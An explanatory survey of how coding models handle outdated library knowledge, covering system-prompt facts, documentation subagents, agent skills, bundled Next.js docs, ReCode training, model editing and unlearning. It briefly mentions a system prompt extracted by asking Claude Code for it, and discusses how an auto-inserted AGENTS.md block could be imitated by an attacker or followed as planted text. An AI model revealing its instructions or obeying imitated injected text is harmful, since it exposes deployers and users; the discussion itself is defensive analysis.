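A deployer can put facts the model can't know in its prompt. Besides the names and products described earlier, the prompt in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains the exact identifiers of four current models. For details that change faster, such as prices and message limits, Anthropic tells the model to say that it doesn't know and to refer the user to the support site, an answer that stays correct when those details change.

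Anthropic also uses the prompt to correct a fact unrelated to its products. It tells the model not to recommend the helpline of NEDA, an American eating disorder charity, because the line no longer works, and names another charity's helpline instead. NEDA closed its line in 2023, about three years before this model's training data ends. Anthropic may have kept the correction because many older pages still give the NEDA number, or the correction may be left over from an earlier prompt.

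Facts in a prompt go out of date too. In the prompt for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic listed five "most recent publicly available models", and only one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, is still on the list in the Fable 5.1 prompt. In that later prompt, Anthropic described Fable 5.1 as the newest model in its family, which was true for at most ten weeks because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9.

The date is the easiest fact to supply, and Anthropic once gave it as the main example of what its prompts are for. But stating a date or version may do little by itself. *LibEvoBench* (2026), a test of version-specific coding, found no measurable improvement in any model family when the request stated the library version. A model that has mixed up several versions of a function in training needs to be given the correct one.

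A system prompt also reaches only some users, and outside developers who use Anthropic's API have to write their own. In its own apps, Anthropic uses the published version in some chats with web search turned off, and doesn't publish the versions it uses when search is on. Each added fact also takes up room in every conversation, even if nobody asks about it.

### Helpers that read the documentation

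A whole product manual would not fit comfortably in a prompt, so Claude Code has a helper, claude-code-guide, for questions about Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, it is a subagent, a separate model session with its own context and tools that returns only a summary to the main session. It runs on Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest line of models.

*Claude Code System Prompt* (lightcap, 2025) is an unofficial copy of Claude Code's system prompt from November 2025. lightcap got it by asking the agent for it and doesn't guarantee that it is accurate. In this copy, the main model should call the guide whenever a user asks a question such as "can Claude Code..." or "are you able...", or wants code that uses Anthropic's toolkit for building agents. The guide can search the web, fetch pages and read local files, and should base its answer on the official documentation.

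This is a sensible design for preventing false denials. Like the "search_first" instruction in Anthropic's chat apps, it depends on the kind of question rather than the model's confidence. The current information comes from the documentation, so a small model with an early cutoff is enough.

But the guide helps only when someone asks. If the main model wrongly concludes mid-task that Claude Code lacks a feature, nothing triggers a lookup. The copy also tells the main model to generally trust what its subagents return, so a mistake by the guide would probably reach the user. The guide's requests also count toward the user's usage limits.

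Google offers outside developers something similar, a documentation server for the Gemini API with one tool that searches the documentation and another that returns a full page. An agent without access to the server can start from llms.txt, a plain-text index of all the pages. Google also publishes each page in Markdown, a simple text format, so that menus and layout code don't waste context.

Google also suggests rules for a project's AGENTS.md file. One is that the agent should consult the documentation before it writes Gemini code. Others name the current library and the API to use for new applications. The rule that names the library will be wrong as soon as Google replaces that library, which it has already done once, but the instruction to consult the documentation will stay correct as long as the documentation stays in the same place.

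### Google's test of a skill

In *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills*, Schmid and McDonald (2026) measured how much a skill helps models use Google's current libraries. Their skill describes the Gemini API, names the current models and libraries, gives short code samples and lists where to find the documentation.

They wrote 117 prompts asking for Python or TypeScript code for tasks such as building a chatbot or processing documents. In one condition, the model got only the prompt. In the other, it also got the system instruction from Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, along with one tool for opening the skill and another for fetching documentation. An answer failed if it used one of Google's old libraries.

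Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 33 of the 117 prompts (28.2 percent) without the skill and 113 (96.6 percent) with it. Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.0 Flash each passed only 8 prompts (6.8 percent) without the skill and also did very well with it. The older Gemini 2.5 models gained far less. Schmid and McDonald attribute this to weaker reasoning, which is plausible, but the generations differ in other ways too.

The test did not run the generated code, so a program that imports the new library and then calls an invented function would pass. Because the skill names the right library, the test largely measures whether the model opens the skill and follows one line of it. The comparison also somewhat favors the skill, because the model had no tools in the other condition. A coding agent can usually search the web or read the project, and might have found the new library without the skill.

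The test does show that a skill can work if the model opens it. The agent in Vercel's experiment did not open its skill in more than half of cases, but Gemini 3.1 Pro almost certainly opened Google's nearly every time, given its score of 96.6 percent. The Gemini CLI instruction may have encouraged this. The prompts may have helped too, since they were all about the Gemini API and made the skill obviously relevant.

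Some of the remaining failures came from prompts that explicitly ask for Gemini 2.0 models. Every model failed one in which a user asks why long replies from Gemini 2.0 Flash arrive in pieces. An old model name in the request may lead a model to write outdated code, much as deprecated calls in the surrounding code did in experiments by Wang and colleagues.

### Skills that go out of date

A skill records what its author knew when writing it. Schmid and McDonald point out that there is no good way to update skills except for users to do it by hand. They worry that old copies will stay in people's projects, "doing more harm than good". An outdated skill could be worse than none, because a model that might have treated its own memory as unreliable has a reason to follow official instructions.

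The Next.js developers used to publish skills that explained the framework's conventions. They retired these skills in version 16.3, once the documentation reached agents another way. The developers ask users to run an update command that removes the old skills, but anyone who misses the announcement will still have them.

Even a prompt update may not take effect immediately. Google notes that most agents load skills only when they start, so a session already running keeps using the old copy.

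### Documentation inside the package

Since version 16.2, the Next.js package has included a folder of documentation for the installed version. When a team upgrades, the documentation changes with the code. If a project stays on an older release, from 16.2 on, the agent reads the documentation for that release. This protects against code that is too new or too old for the project, and the agent needs no network connection.

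An agent still has to know that the folder exists. From version 16.3, `next dev`, the command that starts the development server, checks for a coding agent. If it finds one, it adds a short block of text to the project's AGENTS.md file or updates the existing block. It leaves the rest of the file alone, and a team can turn the feature off.

The block is headed "This is NOT the Next.js you know". In it, the developers warn the agent that functions, conventions and file structure may differ from its training data. They tell it to read the relevant guide in the folder before writing any code and to pay attention to deprecation notices.

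The block also gives the path of the file in the installed package that generates it, presumably because the text can look suspicious. It contains instructions and appears in the project while the agent is working, although neither the agent nor the user wrote it. A careful agent might take it for planted text or delete it as an unrelated change. With the path, the agent can open the file and confirm where the block came from. An attacker could imitate the wording, so the path protects an agent only if the agent checks the file.

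Next.js cites Vercel's January experiment as evidence for this approach. The leading agents now pass all of the framework's tasks even without the file, so for them the benefit may be fewer mistakes along the way, which a pass rate doesn't measure.

The framework's error messages also include current guidance. When a page loads data in a way that delays its display, the message lists three possible fixes and links to a page written for agents about that error. This helps an agent that never opened the documentation, but only when something fails.

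Next.js also has an experimental feature, off by default, that lets agents report problems, including missing or conflicting documentation. The agent collects these problems as it works and drafts an anonymized report at the end, and the user decides whether to send it.

Bundled documentation is limited because every library would need its own. A typical project uses dozens of packages, and if each added a block to AGENTS.md, the file would take up a lot of context in every session.

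### Why not just train on the new documentation?

A model trained on new documentation may still need to look it up, because it can memorize the text without being able to answer questions about it. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) gives an example using cyclopts, a Python library in a version newer than the models' training data. It took the signatures of 67 of the library's functions and other public parts. A signature lists the arguments that a function accepts. In one setup, a model with 4 billion parameters trained on three listings of each signature and memorized them. But when asked in ordinary prose for, say, the name of a function's second argument, the model was right only 2.7 percent of the time.

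A model can therefore reproduce a text without being able to use what is in it. Ordinary training data avoids this problem because it contains each fact in many forms, including, for an established function, thousands of programs that use it. Those programs don't exist yet for a function released last week.

Researchers have tried more targeted kinds of training. One teaches a model to use update notes better, another replaces an old function with a new one in the model's weights, and a third suppresses the old function without specifying a replacement.

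### Reinforcement learning on update notes

A model that has the update note in front of it may still write the old code. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, call this "laziness" about outside information and tried to train it away. Their method works in four steps:

1. They collected about 2,000 real changes from the release notes of data science libraries such as NumPy and PyTorch. For each change, GPT-4 wrote a piece of code in the old form and an equivalent piece in the new form, and human experts checked both.
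2. The model sees the update note and the old code, and tries to rewrite the code for the new version. It makes eight attempts.
3. A program scores each attempt by comparing it with the correct new code.
4. Training adjusts the weights so that attempts like the better ones become more likely.

The main part of the score depends on similarity, which runs from 0 to 1:

score = 3.5 × similarity − 1.5

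A perfect match earns 2 points, and an 80 percent match earns 1.3. Code that breaks the programming language's rules gets −2. The model can also gain or lose a point for its answer's layout. The model got slightly worse when the researchers rewarded only the layout, so the gains below came from learning to rewrite code and not merely from extra practice.

The test, a set of programming problems called CodeUpdateArena, used a different task and different updates. The model reads about an update and then writes a new function that uses it. Another language model made up the updates, so no model can have learned them in training. The table compares the better-performing version of ReCode with supervised fine-tuning on the same data. The last column shows scores on HumanEval+, a general coding test.

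| Model | Training | Update problems solved | General coding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | None | 67.3 percent | 84.1 percent |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 69.4 percent | 70.2 percent |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | ReCode | 78.7 percent | 81.7 percent |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | None | 59.1 percent | 71.3 percent |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 53.4 percent | 64.0 percent |
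| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | ReCode | 63.6 percent | 68.9 percent |

ReCode brought the small Qwen model level with an untrained reasoning model of 32 billion parameters, which solved 78.2 percent. It cost each model 2.4 points on the general test. Supervised fine-tuning did much more damage there, and made DeepSeek-Coder worse even at the update problems. (For Qwen, the paper gives the damage as 11.7 points, but its own scores differ by 13.9.)

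Lin and colleagues criticize CodeUpdateArena as unrealistic because one of its problems relies on an invented argument to a NumPy function. For ReCode this is more of a strength, because the model could not have already known about the argument, so its improvement must come from using the notes better.

The training also helped with problems that involved several updates at once, although each ReCode training problem had only one. In a small sample of 20 such problems, the Qwen model solved 12 after training, up from 7. The researchers tested only two models, both with 7 billion parameters. They also supplied the right note every time, so the training did not teach the models to look for corrections.

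### Editing one function at a time

Model editing changes a small part of a model's weights to replace one piece of knowledge. For example, it can update a model that still uses the function torch.svd, which PyTorch's developers deprecated in favor of torch.linalg.svd. The editing method takes code that the model would complete with the old name, finds the weights that most affect that completion, and adjusts them until the model produces the new name.

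Lin and colleagues tried ten editing methods on three models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. They started from the pairs of old and new functions that Wang and colleagues had collected and kept only pieces of code that the model completed with the old function. That left 82 pairs and more than 3,000 pieces of code.

A good edit has to pass four tests. The model should use the new function in the code used to make the edit, in a reworded version of that code, and in different code that needs the same function. It should also still complete unrelated code as it did before. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Coder 3B. The first three columns show how often the model used the new function, and the last shows how often it still called the same function as before in unrelated code.

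| Method | Code used for the edit | Reworded code | Different code | Unrelated code unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.7 percent | 5.1 percent | 2.6 percent | 99.3 percent |
| GRACE | 97.8 percent | 6.3 percent | 2.8 percent | 99.2 percent |
| AdaLoRA | 98.1 percent | 89.5 percent | 71.4 percent | 49.2 percent |
| AdaLoRA-L | 98.2 percent | 90.8 percent | 74.3 percent | 88.1 percent |
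| ReplaceAPI | 97.8 percent | 84.4 percent | 97.2 percent | 99.2 percent |

GRACE stores each correction in an added memory that responds only to very similar input. This harms nothing else, but the model learns so little that changing a few variable names is enough to make it use the old function again. AdaLoRA adjusts weights throughout the model, so the correction carries over to new code, but about half of the unrelated completions also change.

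Lin and colleagues designed AdaLoRA-L to limit this damage. They measured how strongly each of the model's layers affects the choice of each function. Layers that matter for every function probably hold general knowledge, so AdaLoRA-L does not change them and edits only those that matter for the function in question. An edit takes about four seconds on a single graphics card.

ReplaceAPI, the last row, comes from Wang and colleagues and doesn't change the model's weights. A program scans the model's output for deprecated names, swaps in the new name and has the model continue from there. This roughly doubles the time per completion and needs an up-to-date list of names. Lin and colleagues argue that editing the model is better when the arguments have changed as well as the name, because an edited model more often gets the whole line right. On the code used in the edit, Qwen gets 64 percent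 of lines right with AdaLoRA-L and 23 percent with ReplaceAPI. On different code, the figures are 21 and 23 percent, so the edited model seems mostly to have memorized particular lines.

### Unlearning the old function

Editing also assumes there is one right replacement. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*. They had a model complete the same code five times, where the program checks whether an object has reached its goal. One completion used the deprecated torch.norm and one used its official replacement. The other three measured closeness in other ways, which may be just as good. An edit would push all five toward the official replacement.

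Unlearning only makes the model less likely to use the old function. Liu and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on three models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters, and gradient difference gave the best balance. It lowers the probability of completions that contain the deprecated function, while also raising the probability of completions without that function that the model had already written for the same code. Raising the probability of those completions helps preserve the rest of the model's behavior.

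The table shows results on code the researchers held back from training. The general coding test is HumanEval, an earlier version of HumanEval+.

| Model | Completions with the old function | Completions with the official replacement | Unrelated code unchanged | General coding test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 33.9 → 5.1 percent | 20.0 → 35.8 percent | 95.2 percent | 51.8 → 51.2 percent |
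| StarCoder2 3B | 28.1 → 3.8 percent | 14.5 → 15.1 percent | 85.2 percent | 31.7 → 31.1 percent |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 30.3 → 2.3 percent | 16.7 → 19.6 percent | 76.5 percent | 57.3 → 57.9 percent |

General coding ability remained, but up to a quarter of the calls in unrelated code changed. A cruder method, which trains the model on random answers in place of the old function, removed that function almost completely but also cut Qwen's score on the general test from 51.8 to 0.6 percent. In the example with the moving object, four of the five completions from a model trained this way were empty. Training with gradient difference took about eight hours on average, while one edit took seconds.

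Liu and colleagues also retested AdaLoRA-L and found much worse side effects. Lin and colleagues had reported that editing left general coding ability almost unchanged, with Qwen's score falling from 46.9 to 46.3 percent. In the retest, Qwen's score fell from 51.8 to 4.3 percent and DeepSeek-Coder's from 57.3 percent to zero. Three researchers worked on both papers, so Liu and colleagues are unlikely to have misapplied the method.

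The number of edits may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues describe their editing as large-scale, while the earlier results may reflect single edits or small batches. Neither paper tests this, and the setups differ in other ways, since DeepSeek-Coder scored 29.9 percent before any editing in one paper and 57.3 percent in the other. But a new library version often changes many functions at once, so the worse result is more relevant in practice.

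A more basic problem with the evidence on both editing and unlearning is that most of the functions studied were already deprecated when the models' training data ended. The models had probably seen the new form and preferred the old one, so their knowledge was not strictly out of date. Liu and colleagues found that functions deprecated after the cutoff were much harder to remove. After unlearning, StarCoder2 still used them in 16.0 percent of completions, against 3.5 percent for functions deprecated earlier, and DeepSeek-Coder used them in 12.2 percent, against 1.7 percent. The size of the gap is uncertain because only three functions for one model and seven for the other were deprecated after the cutoff, but unlearning seems to work worst on these functions, where people most need it.

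### What happens at the next change?

PyTorch's least-squares function has changed names twice. Version 1.2 deprecated torch.gels in favor of torch.lstsq, which torch.linalg.lstsq later replaced. Editing a model after the first change would have taught it a function that the second change made obsolete. A ReCode-trained model, given the new update note, rewrote torch.gels directly as torch.linalg.lstsq.

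| Remedy | Speed of an update | Reach | Main cost | At the next change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact in a system prompt | As fast as someone can edit it | One deployer's users | Room in every conversation | Someone has to edit it again |
| Skill | Depends on each user | People who install it | Upkeep, and the risk of old copies | Old copies remain until users update |
| Documentation in the package | Arrives with the upgrade | Agents in that project that read it | Reading time | New documentation comes with the new version |
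| Training on update notes | None needed for a new fact | Every use of that model | One training run and a small loss of general ability | Someone has to supply the new note |
| Model editing | Seconds for each edit, plus testing | Every use of that copy of the model | Damage to other knowledge | A new edit |
| Unlearning | Hours, plus testing | Every use of that copy of the model | Damage to other knowledge | A new round of training |

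A change to the weights affects every user of the model, which is also a drawback. A team on PyTorch 1.8, for example, still needs torch.lstsq, and a model with that function edited out would write broken code for them. Documentation for the installed version would be right for each team. Edits are also lost when the deployer moves to the model's successor, and customers usually can't make them at all if the company keeps its weights private.

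Companies that train models have better options than these experiments suggest. They can mix recent material into a broad round of post-training, as Google did for its new library, and test the result before release. This probably damages the model less than a series of narrow edits would, but it is slow and helps only with changes the company already knows about.

Changing the weights has the advantage of working even when the agent looks nothing up. That matters for code completion in an editor, where a suggestion has to appear almost immediately. An agent that spends minutes or hours on a task can spare a few seconds to read.

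### Training the habit of checking

A developer could also train a model to check for current information instead of teaching it particular facts. Facts about a fast-changing library may well be wrong within two years, but the habit of checking the installed version stays useful however often the library changes. The habit also extends to libraries that the training didn't cover.

ReCode is the closest evidence that such a habit can be trained. The model was trained on real updates and then did better on invented ones, so it had learned something more general than the 2,000 changes in its training data. But this training covered only the last step of the habit. The earlier steps are suspecting that something has changed, deciding that a check is worth the time and finding the right page. Results for these are mixed. The training in *Search Wisely* brought a modest gain and training on the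 TicToc scenarios a larger one, both in small models.

ReCode's update notes were always correct and relevant, so a model could do well by obeying every note. Nobody tested what the trained models do with a false note. The experiments in *MemToC* suggest they might follow it, since fine-tuning made Qwen2.5 7B more likely to accept tool results whether or not they were right. A better training set would include pages that are out of date or describe another version, along with many tasks where nothing has changed and checking only wastes time.

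Checking also works only if the agent can reach a current source. A web search can return old pages, and an agent without a network connection can't search at all. Some libraries solve both problems by including documentation in the installed package.
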